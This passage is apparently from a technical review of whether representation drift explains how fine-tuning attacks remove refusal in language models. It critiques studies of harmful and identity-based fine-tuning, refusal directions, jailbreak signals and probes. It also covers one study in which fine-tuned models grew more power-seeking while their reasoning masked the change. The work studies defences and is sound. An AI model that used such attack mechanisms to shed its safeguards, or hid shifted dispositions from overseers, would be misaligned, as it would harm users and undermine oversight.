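Even with the missing terms, the derivation explains only why fine-tuning moves vectors. The algebra is the same whether $\tilde{W}$ comes from harmful examples, film reviews or recipes. Explaining the loss of safety would also require showing why harmful data produces movement that affects refusal. Huang and colleagues suggest that the displaced vector may no longer encode the right information about the prompt. Measuring distance can't test this, because a vector can move a long way and still carry the same information.

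### The t-SNE plots

*Vaccine* also illustrates drift with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Each point represents one example from the alignment data. Huang and colleagues observe that the points move in a specific direction when the harmful share is high.

A t-SNE plot is poor evidence for a direction because the method distorts the space to preserve neighbourhoods, so an arrow across the plot may not correspond to any single direction among the original vectors. Gaps between groups of points are also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any plot with well-separated clusters could have come from data with strongly separated clusters or from data with arbitrarily weakly separated ones. In one example, two clear clusters appear although all the original points are almost equally far apart.

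Other theorems do show that t-SNE recovers round, well-separated clusters. But *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that these results rely on an unusual setting for the factor by which t-SNE multiplies the attraction between neighbours early in its run. In the theorems, this factor grows with the number of points, but in practice it is usually fixed at 12.

There is a simpler way to check for a common direction, which is to work with the original vectors. If $\Delta(t)$ is the displacement of prompt $t$, the ratio

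$$\frac{\big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \Delta(t) \big\rVert_2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert \Delta(t) \rVert_2}$$

equals 1 when all the prompts move in exactly the same direction and is close to 0 when their movements cancel. Even a high ratio wouldn't show that the movement is harmful, since learning a new answer format could also push every prompt the same way.

### Later measurements

The survey by Huang and colleagues reuses the 2024 figures for Llama-2-7B and adds no new drift measurements. They say that nobody yet knows whether all harmful fine-tuning attacks cause drift. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) base a new defence on the earlier work's drift explanation, so their use of it isn't independent support.

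The same group repeated the measurement in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), again using Llama-2-7B but varying the learning rate and the number of passes through the fine-tuning data. Drift kept growing with both, but the harmful score soon levelled off. With fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems mixed with harmful examples, the score rose from 52.8 at the lowest learning rate to 80.1 at a rate 100 times higher, but was still 79.8 when the rate was 100 times higher again. Increasing the number of passes from 1 to 40 raised it only from 76.5 to 78.7. The plateau doesn't rule out a causal role for drift, because a model that already gives unsafe answers to most prompts has little safety left to lose. But distance is no longer a useful measure of lost safety once most of the damage is done.

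In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues also greatly reduced the drift after the attack by setting to zero the weights that mattered most for harmful text. In their main test, this lowered the harmful score from 79.4 to 64.6, so most answers were still unsafe. The result fits the drift account, but removing those weights could also have weakened the model's ability to write harmful answers.

For newer models the evidence is mixed. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which proposes a way to find training data that damages safety, compares fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples ranked most damaging with fine-tuning on the 1,000 ranked least damaging. In Llama-series models, the vectors for harmful prompts shifted markedly after training on the most damaging examples but stayed close to the original model's after training on the least damaging. This agrees with the 2024 trend, but the method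 also uses representations to rank the data, so the ranking and the measured shift aren't fully independent.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that start to misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data. It makes a more controlled comparison by pairing each dangerous answer with a benign answer to the same prompt and fine-tuning four models separately on the two sets. In the Llama model, benign training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training but only 21% as much predicted misalignment. In the Qwen model, the figures were 65% and 39%. Dangerous training moved the models further, but the difference in distance was too small to account for the difference in predicted misalignment. These distances were measured in a space built from features related to alignment, so they aren't directly comparable with those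 in *Vaccine*.

Models that screen content for safety show a similar mismatch. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* fine-tuned three such models on harmless instructions. WildGuard drifted the least, but its refusals fell from seven to one on a test of only 20 prompts (35% to 5%). Distances in different models also have different scales, so the ranking is weak evidence by itself.

In the most direct test, Lu, Sha and colleagues (*Safety Anchor*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its representations and the original model's across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. When they instead fine-tuned the model on 500 film reviews without the penalty, it drifted further than the model that had become harmful.

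This experiment shows that a small total distance doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that distance and harm are unrelated in ordinary attacks, because the penalty favored ways of becoming harmful that didn't increase the distance. It also doesn't rule out that drift in a particular direction matters. For example, the total distance could be 35 at both step 120 and step 480 while the component along the refusal direction, which might control refusal, grew from 0 to 20. This would happen if the movement in all other directions shrank from 35 to about 29.

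## Does movement along the refusal direction follow lost refusal more closely?

Movement along refusal-related directions seems to track lost refusal better than total distance does, at least across versions of one model under one kind of fine-tuning. It is much less useful for predicting which prompts a model will stop refusing, though the main evidence for this comes from models trained on harmless data. The least informative result is the strongest correlation, which was measured in a single model over the course of its training.

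### One model at six checkpoints

Asif and Amiri followed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they measured subspace drift and alignment, which is the proportion of a harmful prompt's vector length that lies in the original refusal subspace. They also tracked projected magnitude, the length of the part of the vector inside that subspace relative to its length in the aligned model, and interference, the fraction of the training update's length that falls inside the subspace.

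| Step | Projected magnitude | Alignment | Subspace drift | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

Projected magnitude and alignment are almost the same measurement here. Dividing the first by the second gives the relative length of the whole vector, which falls by only about 2% over the run, so the vectors mainly rotated away from the refusal subspace rather than shrinking.

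The starting alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it means that about 83% of a vector's squared length lies in a subspace that seems to have only four of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The vector for a harmful request should also encode its topic and wording, so one possible explanation is that the subspace includes a component that all prompts share. In that case, projected magnitude might also fall for harmless prompts, but Asif and Amiri give no figures for those.

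Asif and Amiri also report that fine-tuning concentrated the vectors on fewer of the four directions, but their figures are inconsistent. They say the largest coordinate's average share rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the average entropy of the shares fell from 1.384 to 1.252. But if the largest of four shares averages 0.53, their average entropy can't exceed about 1.21. Either at least one of the two final figures is wrong, or Asif and Amiri calculated it differently from how they define it.

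### Which attack the checkpoints come from

Asif and Amiri don't name the training data or the method alongside the checkpoint figures. The method was almost certainly representation fine-tuning (ReFT), because the last row matches the values they report elsewhere for ReFT at layer 16. ReFT freezes all of the model's weights and trains a small module that edits hidden representations:

$$\tilde{h} = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

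The matrix $R$ has only a few rows, so $Rh$ summarises the vector $h$ in a few numbers. The module learns target values for those numbers, $Wh + b$, and uses $R^{\top}$ to add the correction to $h$.

Asif and Amiri probably trained on ten synthetic harmful examples, since they discuss these results as part of their ten-example experiment. If so, 1,000 steps are at least 100 passes through the data.

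The ReFT run ended with an attack success rate of 41%, much lower than in the paper's main ten-example attack, which used LoRA. That attack raised the same Llama model's rate to between 69% and 75% on three sets of harmful prompts. Across all five models attacked, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 67.5% to 79%. Even LoRA training on harmless maths problems brought the Llama model's rate to between 34% and 39%, not far below the ReFT result.

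The choice of method also affects what the figures can show about causes. ReFT does not change the weights, so the model can only lose refusal through the edits to its representations. Moving the representations therefore removed refusal, but the part of the movement inside the refusal subspace may not have been responsible. LoRA also changes the weights of later layers, which may then use the same vector differently. Asif and Amiri plot similar trends for LoRA, but a precise relation between projection and refusal under ReFT might not hold for LoRA.

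### Why a correlation over time proves little

Across the six checkpoints, projected magnitude has a correlation of −0.98 with attack success. This isn't strong support for the drift account, because the number of training steps has a correlation of 0.99 with attack success and doesn't itself cause harmful answers. Alignment, subspace drift and interference also have correlations of at least 0.98 in absolute value, so this series can't be used to tell which of them matters.

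As in *Vaccine*, a shared trend doesn't establish a cause. The six checkpoints also come from a single run, and each starts from the result of the last, so they aren't independent and are in some ways closer to one observation than to six.

A common way to deal with shared trends is to correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the levels. This doesn't help here, because there are only five intervals and they differ in length. The change in projected magnitude correlates with the change in attack success at +0.73, which is the wrong sign for the drift account, but the correlation becomes −0.87 if each change is first divided by the number of steps in its interval.

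Equal drops in projection also don't always come with equal rises in attack success in this series. In the first 100 steps, projected magnitude fell by 0.07 and attack success rose by 4 percentage points. In the last 300 steps, projected magnitude fell by only 0.05, but attack success rose by 10 points. This could happen if the model refuses when the projection is above some threshold and more prompts come close to that threshold as training continues, or if other damage was building up.

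### Comparing runs

Comparing runs avoids much of this problem, because a model can reach the same projection after different amounts of training. Asif and Amiri trained several more versions of the model with their defence, which penalises edits inside the refusal subspace. The table below groups checkpoints with similar projected magnitudes from different runs.

| Run | Point in training | Projected magnitude | Attack success rate |
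|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Step 100 | 0.93 | 11% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | Step 400 | 0.93 | 10% |
| Penalty of 0.2 | End | 0.93 | 9% |
| No penalty | Step 200 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Penalty of 0.05 | End | 0.86 | 17% |
| No penalty | Step 400 | 0.79 | 23% |
| Penalty of 0.01 | End | 0.77 | 27% |

Versions with similar projections had similar attack success rates, even when one had trained for much longer, so the number of steps can't explain the similarity. At the end of training, attack success ranged from 7% to 41% depending on the strength of the penalty. These results are considerably better evidence that projection tracks lost refusal than the correlation over time is.

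The evidence still comes from one model and apparently one small set of training examples, and Asif and Amiri give no error bars. They also don't report how far the vectors moved in total. A stronger penalty may have reduced the total distance along with the movement in the refusal subspace, so the comparison can't establish that movement in the subspace predicted lost refusal better than total distance did.

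The relation looks weaker in the two Qwen2.5 models that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless reasoning problems. The share of harmful answers rose by similar amounts, from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. But in the layers that Zhu and colleagues considered most important for safety, the average displacement along the safety direction was clearly negative (away from refusal) in the larger model and close to zero in the smaller one, where opposite movements cancelled out.

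Among runs of the same model, those that move further from refusal don't always give more harmful answers either. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of the smaller model with a penalty on displacement in layers 20 and 21 only. It ended up further from refusal than the version without a penalty, both in layers 20 to 26 (−0.94 against −0.01) and in the layers after them (−5.4 against −2.8). Yet it gave fewer harmful answers, 14.3% against 20.3%. With 300 test prompts, that gap is only about two standard errors. The penalised version also did much worse on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so it may have been damaged in other ways.

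Two penalised versions of the larger model show a clearer mismatch. Both had almost no average displacement in layers 15 to 19, but one gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the prompts and the other to 19.3%. The second version had moved further from refusal in layer 24, so measuring more layers might have distinguished them. But predicting lost refusal would then require knowing in advance which layers to measure.

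In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues took probes for harmful prompts from six aligned models and applied them to the attacked versions. They found a rank correlation of −0.80 between how far the average probe score had moved and how accurately the original threshold still classified the prompts. This correlation concerns the probe's accuracy, not the model's refusals. All the attacked models had almost stopped refusing, yet the probe's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% depending on the model, the layer and the run. The scores had therefore moved by different amounts in models that had lost refusal about equally.

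*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the loss of refusal before fine-tuning, using a fragility score calculated from the original model's representations. The score is high when harmful and harmless prompts separate strongly, especially in later layers, along a direction that differs from the usual refusal direction. Up to seven models were then fine-tuned on as many as 200 harmless examples. Among the models that were safe to begin with, the one with the lowest score ended with the lowest rate of harmful compliance. With at most seven models, this would happen by chance at least one time in seven. The score also measures how the representations are arranged before fine-tuning rather than how they move, so it is at best indirect evidence about drift.

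### Comparing prompts within one model

Another test is whether, within a single fine-tuned model, the prompts whose representations moved furthest are the ones the model stopped refusing. This avoids the main weakness of the checkpoint series. The amount of training can't explain differences between prompts, because every prompt is run through the same two sets of weights, one from before fine-tuning and one from after.

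The two kinds of correlation can give completely different results. Suppose a model refuses prompts whose projection is above 2, and ten harmful prompts start with projections of 2.25, 2.75 and so on up to 6.75. Every projection falls by 0.5 between each checkpoint and the next, so the model answers one more prompt each time. Across checkpoints, the correlation between average projection and the number of prompts answered is exactly −1. But at any single checkpoint, all ten prompts have moved by the same amount, so which ones the model answers depends on their starting projections and can't be predicted from their displacement.

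In this example, projection fully controls refusal, so a weak correlation between movement and lost refusal across prompts wouldn't refute the drift account. The model stops refusing a prompt whose projection falls from 2.5 to 1.5, but still refuses one whose projection falls from 6 to 3, even though the second moved three times as far. A prompt's final position relative to the threshold would predict lost refusal better than the distance it moved.

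Zhu and colleagues ran the prompt-by-prompt test on their two Qwen models. For each of 300 harmful prompts, they averaged the displacement along the safety direction over the layers they had selected. They compared this average with the change in the answer's harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5. The rank correlation was 0.475 in the smaller model (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 0.6) and 0.277 in the larger one (roughly 0.1 to 0.45). Both are statistically significant. Displacement would account for about 23% of the variation in the ranks in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one.

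Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompts displaced further from the safety direction lost more safety, but it is puzzling that both correlations they report are positive. A move away from refusal gives a negative displacement and a more harmful answer gives a higher rating, so the correlation should be negative if they are right. The most likely explanation is that they subtracted the new rating from the old one, so that a loss of safety counted as negative. They don't say which order they used, and if they subtracted the old rating from the new one, the result would contradict their conclusion.

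They also left out every prompt whose rating stayed the same, which reduced the 300 prompts to 99 for the smaller model and 97 for the larger. A useful predictor should also identify the prompts whose ratings don't change. If the excluded prompts moved as far as the rest, the correlation across all 300 could be much weaker.

A change in answer format may explain some of the association. The training data contained long passages of reasoning before each answer, and the fine-tuned models began to do the same for about half of the harmful prompts. In the smaller model, 41.7% of the answers with extended reasoning were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without it. In the larger model, the figures were 39.2% and 4.2%. A model about to start a reasoning passage probably has a different vector at the end of the prompt from one about to refuse. The switch to extended reasoning could therefore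 produce both the displacement and the harmful answer, even if displacement along the safety direction itself had no effect. Comparing only prompts answered in the same format would help to test this.

Noise in the ratings has the opposite effect and makes a real relation look weaker. Zhu and colleagues used one answer per prompt from each model. The judge was fairly consistent, since repeated judging changed the harmful-or-not verdict for only four or five of the 300 prompts. But one answer isn't enough to distinguish a prompt the model would nearly always refuse from one it would answer almost half the time.

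Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by sampling 20 answers to each prompt and calculating how often each model failed to refuse. To correct the correlation between two models for the remaining noise, they divided it by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of rates. If the rating changes in the Qwen experiment had a reliability of 0.5 and the displacements were free of noise, a similar correction would raise the two correlations to about 0.67 and 0.39. The actual reliabilities are unknown, so these numbers only illustrate the possible effect of noise.

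After this correction, non-refusal rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models that were built from the same pretrained model but saw their safety-training examples in a different order. Prompt-by-prompt refusal is therefore stable enough to study if researchers sample enough answers. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model's overall harmfulness changed with the random seed used for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used one seed for each model, so the difference between 0.475 and 0.277 may not be due to model size.

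The two Qwen models were also selected because they had become less safe. The same reasoning data didn't increase harmful answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or in two models from other families. More importantly, none of the training data were harmful. Training on harmful requests with compliant answers might move the vectors more directly along the refusal direction, which could strengthen the correlation. But if that training removed nearly all refusals, it could weaken the correlation, because refusal would then vary little between prompts.

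### Putting the refusal direction back

Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back to an attacked Llama-3.1-8B model, using several ranges of layers and four strengths. The best setting raised refusal to 37%, compared with 92% in the aligned model. If the loss of refusal came mainly from a drop along that direction, adding it back should have undone most of the loss. When they instead replaced the whole vector with the aligned model's vector at a single well-chosen layer, refusal returned to between 90% and 95%.

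Strengthening the refusal direction can also produce a high projection and frequent refusals without restoring the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In a Qwen model, one setting raised refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, compared with none for the aligned model.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the single direction that best summarised the difference between the aligned and attacked vectors. Restoring only the difference along this direction brought refusal to 82% at one layer of OLMo-2-13B and 100% at another, but to at most 35% in the Llama model. In one Llama run, restoring everything except that direction produced 68% refusal, compared with 3% for restoring that direction alone. These tests used only 40 prompts, but the gaps are too large to be sampling noise.

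In some models, one direction may contain nearly everything the attack changed, while in others it contains only a small part. Movement along that direction could still predict lost refusal in the second kind of model if the rest of the damage grew with it, but it would then be an indicator of the damage rather than its main cause. The test with the refusal direction isn't conclusive because Lee and colleagues added the direction at a few fixed strengths. Restoring each prompt to its own original projection would be a more exact test.

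### Direction and total size

Experiments on training data also suggest that direction is only part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues compared harmless training examples whose gradients (the weight changes that training on them would favour) conflicted strongly with safety and examples whose gradients conflicted little. In a model with extra safety training, choosing 100 examples with little conflict lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%. But the rate stayed above 52% in every version of the model they tried, even with the examples that conflicted least. They conclude that general drift from fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusal, and that the direction of the gradients affects how severely.

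*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes a stronger case that direction matters. It reports that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves a model's weights toward directions associated with danger, and argues that the size of the change alone can't isolate the loss of safety. It scores each training example by how far the resulting update points in a dangerous direction, minus how far it points in a safe one. Both studies concern changes in the weights, which don't translate directly into changes in the representations.

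Projection is probably better than total distance for comparing runs of the same model under the same method. In Asif and Amiri's experiments, it predicted attack success in such runs to within a few percentage points. Total distance failed a similar test, since Lu and colleagues held it steady while harmful answers became far more common. For individual prompts, the best available correlation is below 0.5 and its sign is uncertain. Measuring both distance and projection for the same prompts after the same harmful attack, with several answers per prompt and several training seeds, would settle the comparison much better than adding checkpoints from a single run.

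## Can drift and refusal come apart?

Two attacks can remove a model's refusal equally well while moving its representations by very different amounts. Representations can also move a long way while the model's answers barely change. Both results are evidence against the simplest version of the drift account, in which more movement always means less refusal. A version that counts only movement along certain directions, or past a threshold, fits these results better but is harder to test.

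### Two attacks with equal harm

Leong and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways. The explicit attack trained the model on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The identity attack trained it on Qi and colleagues' ten harmless conversations with an absolutely obedient agent. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers to harmful test requests from 1 to 5. The average rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 after either attack, and about three-quarters of the answers received a 5. Leong and colleagues picked versions of the two attacked models with closely matching ratings, so differences inside the models can't be explained simply by one attack having done more harm.

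They then measured how far the vectors had moved at each layer. The explicit attack moved the vectors for harmful prompts much further than those for harmless ones. The identity attack moved both kinds about as far as the explicit attack had moved the harmless ones. The vectors for harmful prompts therefore moved much less under the identity attack, although the answers were just as harmful.

Leong and colleagues used a probe built on the aligned model to test whether the attacked models still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They wrote 110 harmful requests and took 110 everyday instructions from Alpaca. They used half of these prompts to find a harmfulness direction at the last prompt token for each layer of the aligned model, and the other half to test the probe on all three models.

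In the aligned model, the probe separated the two kinds of prompt well from about layer 14 to the end of the network. Its accuracy across layers was almost the same after the identity attack. After the explicit attack, the probe still worked well from layer 14 to layer 19 but was much less accurate in later layers. The same patterns appeared on a second test set built from other sources.

Leong and colleagues' measurements don't quite establish their conclusion that the identity attack moved the vectors at right angles to the harmfulness direction. If the attack had shifted all prompts equally along that direction, as in case C of the two-dimensional example, the distances would also have been equal and the AUC would not have changed. They also used F1, an accuracy measure that depends on a fixed cut-off. A large shared shift would probably have lowered F1, but a moderate one might have gone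 unnoticed and still been enough to switch refusal off.

### How each attack changed the first word

The two attacks also changed the first word of the answer differently. Leong and colleagues compared the scores that the models gave to common first tokens before and after each attack:

| | Explicit attack | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmfulness rating | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |
| Movement of harmful prompts | much more than harmless | about the same as harmless |
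| Carried-over probe | drops after layer 19 | close to the aligned model |
| Change in score of "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Average change, suppressed tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average change, boosted tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

The suppressed tokens were mostly openings for refusals, and the boosted ones were mostly openings for compliant answers, such as "Here". The explicit attack suppressed the refusal tokens through MLP blocks in roughly layers 18 to 23, the same layers where the probe began to fail. The identity attack caused little of this suppression in the MLP blocks. Both attacks boosted the compliant tokens through the last MLP block and the attention blocks after layer 23. So the identity attack seems to have left more of the push towards refusal in place than the explicit attack did, and overridden it near the end of the network.

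This helps explain how unequal drift can produce equal harm. The first word depends on which token has the highest score, and once "Here" is well ahead of "Sorry", a larger lead makes almost no difference. A drop of 5.1 in the score of "Sorry" already cuts its odds by a factor of about 160 relative to a token whose score hasn't changed. The further drop under the explicit attack would move the vector more but could hardly make the model more compliant.

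The damage also went beyond the first word. Leong and colleagues forced the attacked models to start with part of a refusal written by the aligned model. Even with 50 tokens of refusal, the rate of unsafe answers was about half the rate without them, and results were generally worse for the identity attack. Drift at the last prompt token can't fully explain this, because the models were continuing a refusal they hadn't generated. Guo and colleagues found a much stronger recovery when they forced a refusal opening on a Llama-3.1 model, so this damage may depend on the model or the training.

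The comparison covers one model and ten training examples per attack. Within those limits, it shows that a model can lose refusal without extra movement in its representations of harmful prompts, though a shift shared by all prompts could still have caused the loss.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Leong and colleagues interpret their probe as a test of whether the model recognises harm. But they computed the probe's direction in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction, so the probe could equally be detecting that the model is about to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart in an aligned model, because it refuses most requests it represents as harmful.

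*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) argues that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. It compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it. Both positions can draw on the whole request, but removing the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

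To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed the centre of the vectors for harmful requests that a model refused, and the centre for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared the requests the model had handled wrongly with these two centres. Harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model had refused were closer to the accepted harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and to the refused harmful requests at the end of the template.

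The mean differences at the two positions give a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a prompt could cause harm. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No", which here means that the request is safe. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote negative words more than a judgment that something is harmful.

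A reader of the blog post about this work objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering refusal words, and that it would be worth studying whether models represent the act of declining at all.

The separation also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. A drop in projection at a middle layer of the Llama model could therefore reflect a weaker harmfulness signal, a weaker refusal signal or both.

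Chua and colleagues mainly studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal without changing the weights. Successful prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harmfulness signal. Successful prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. A high projection on the refusal direction at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee refusal, even in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

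### Do attacked models still recognise harmful requests?

If harmful fine-tuning removed only the refusal signal, a model would still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Zhao and colleagues report something like this. After they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. They also say on their project page, though not in the paper's abstract, that the fine-tuning had little effect on the model's "beliefs" about refusal. If that is right, it is a serious problem for the drift account, because refusal would have disappeared while the internal signal most closely tied to it barely changed.

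However, Zhao and colleagues define a belief by which group of vectors a request falls into, so a request's vector can drift most of the way to the boundary without the belief changing. If fine-tuning also moved the boundary that later layers use, the model could start to comply while every request stayed in its original group.

Harmless fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect on recognition. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and projected harmful prompts onto two directions: a harmlessness direction, from harmful to harmless prompts, and a compliance direction, from refusals to compliant answers. Projections on the compliance direction rose considerably from the middle layers onwards, while those on the harmlessness direction rose only slightly. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separated in two-dimensional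 plots. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harm but had become more compliant. However, the sizes of the two changes are hard to compare unless each is divided by the gap between the groups that define its direction.

Other results suggest that harmful fine-tuning changes how models represent harm. The large average rotation in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* was in directions related to harmfulness. Across the five models in that study, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. But a rotation doesn't prove that a model has lost information about harm, and neither does the failure of a carried-over probe, such as the drop Leong and colleagues found after layer 19.

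Even a signal that survives intact may be weak evidence of safety. Harmful and harmless requests usually contain different words, and a model that no longer refuses anything still processes those words. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used reworded and disguised requests to test this concern on 15 models that they had not attacked.

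They first checked whether a harm score reflects the request or the model's own decision. For two models $A$ and $B$, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. If $\pi_{AB}$ is the probability that $A$'s score ranks a prompt that $A$ refused above one that $A$ answered, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for $B$, they compute

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

On these prompts, $B$ answered whatever $A$ refused. $\Pi_{AB}$ must therefore be 0 for a score that ranks prompts identically in both models, and it is positive if the score follows each model's own decisions. Mishra and colleagues confirmed that scores from the end of the instruction were mostly shared between models, whereas scores from the end of the template followed each model's decisions.

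The shared signal was not very robust. In every model, a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in the prompt ranked prompts by harmfulness better than Zhao and colleagues' original detector did. Better probes at the same position only matched a classifier that used a general-purpose summary of the text. A harmfulness signal that survives fine-tuning may therefore reflect only the request's topic. That would fit Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning disrupts a later step, but it is weak evidence that much of the safety training has survived.

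Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between harmfulness and refusal by training a model to activate both signals on harmful requests. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to return the model's jailbreak resistance to its original level. They measured the model's answers during this attack but not the two signals, so it isn't clear whether the attack weakened one of the signals or only their effect on the answer.

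### Internal change that reasoning hides

In the reverse case, a model's representations move while its answers hardly change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found this in Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. He fine-tuned it with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so the model trained only on correct answers serves as a control.

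The main test measured self-interest rather than refusal. It used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether the model would decline options that gave it more resources or access than its task required. Kaplan also measured movement at layer 16 along a direction associated with power-seeking. The table shows self-interest as the percentage-point change in aligned answers relative to the control, and the internal shift as a percentage of the shift at 100% harmful data.

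| Share of harmful data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

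With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data was almost indistinguishable from the control. With reasoning off, the same model gave 30 points fewer aligned answers, in line with the internal shift. Kaplan also took the internal measurements with reasoning off, which makes this agreement less surprising. These measurements describe the model before it has reasoned, so they don't necessarily predict what it says afterwards.

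In a separate run with the 75% model, only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop in aligned answers from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but only one of four such comparisons was clearly different from no reasoning. The reasoning text was mostly aligned too, and fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training may have mainly affected direct answers, since the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning may help restore the behaviour the model learned in its original safety training.

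The control model is a second example, and it holds with reasoning on or off. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking measurement about twice as far as the harmful advice then moved it, yet the control was no more self-interested than the original model. A large movement along a direction named after a trait can therefore leave that trait unchanged in the answers. Small differences in internal shifts between models mean little, because two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave shifts that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

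Kaplan's evidence on refusal is weaker, because that test had only 35 harmful requests. The control's refusal rate was 31 percentage points lower than the original model's with reasoning off, but only 9 points lower with reasoning on. The smaller drop could be noise, and Kaplan treats the comparison as exploratory. Still, it suggests that reasoning can hide a loss of refusal as well as a change in self-interest.

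### Can the drift account accommodate these cases?

The drift account could still be right if only movement along certain directions matters. Arditi and colleagues' interventions support this idea, since changing one direction was enough to switch refusal on or off. The identity attack might have moved all prompts a short way along the refusal direction, while the explicit attack moved harmful prompts a long way in many directions. Kaplan's control doesn't rule this out either, because the power-seeking direction comes from the difference between example responses, and he didn't test whether moving the model along it changes its behavior.

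The identity attack is still some evidence against this reply. Leong and colleagues' direction is very similar to a refusal direction, and their probe worked almost as well after that attack as before it. Anyone defending the reply has to suppose that a shared shift was large enough to end most refusals but too small to affect F1 much. Measuring the average change in projection for each kind of prompt would settle this. If it was close to zero at every layer, movement along that direction can't explain why the model stopped refusing.

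The other reply is that drift has no visible effect until it passes a threshold. This could explain why two attacks with unequal drift did equal harm, especially since an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 leaves little room for either to score higher. It might also seem to explain the Qwen results with reasoning on, where the answers changed little until the harmful share reached 90%.

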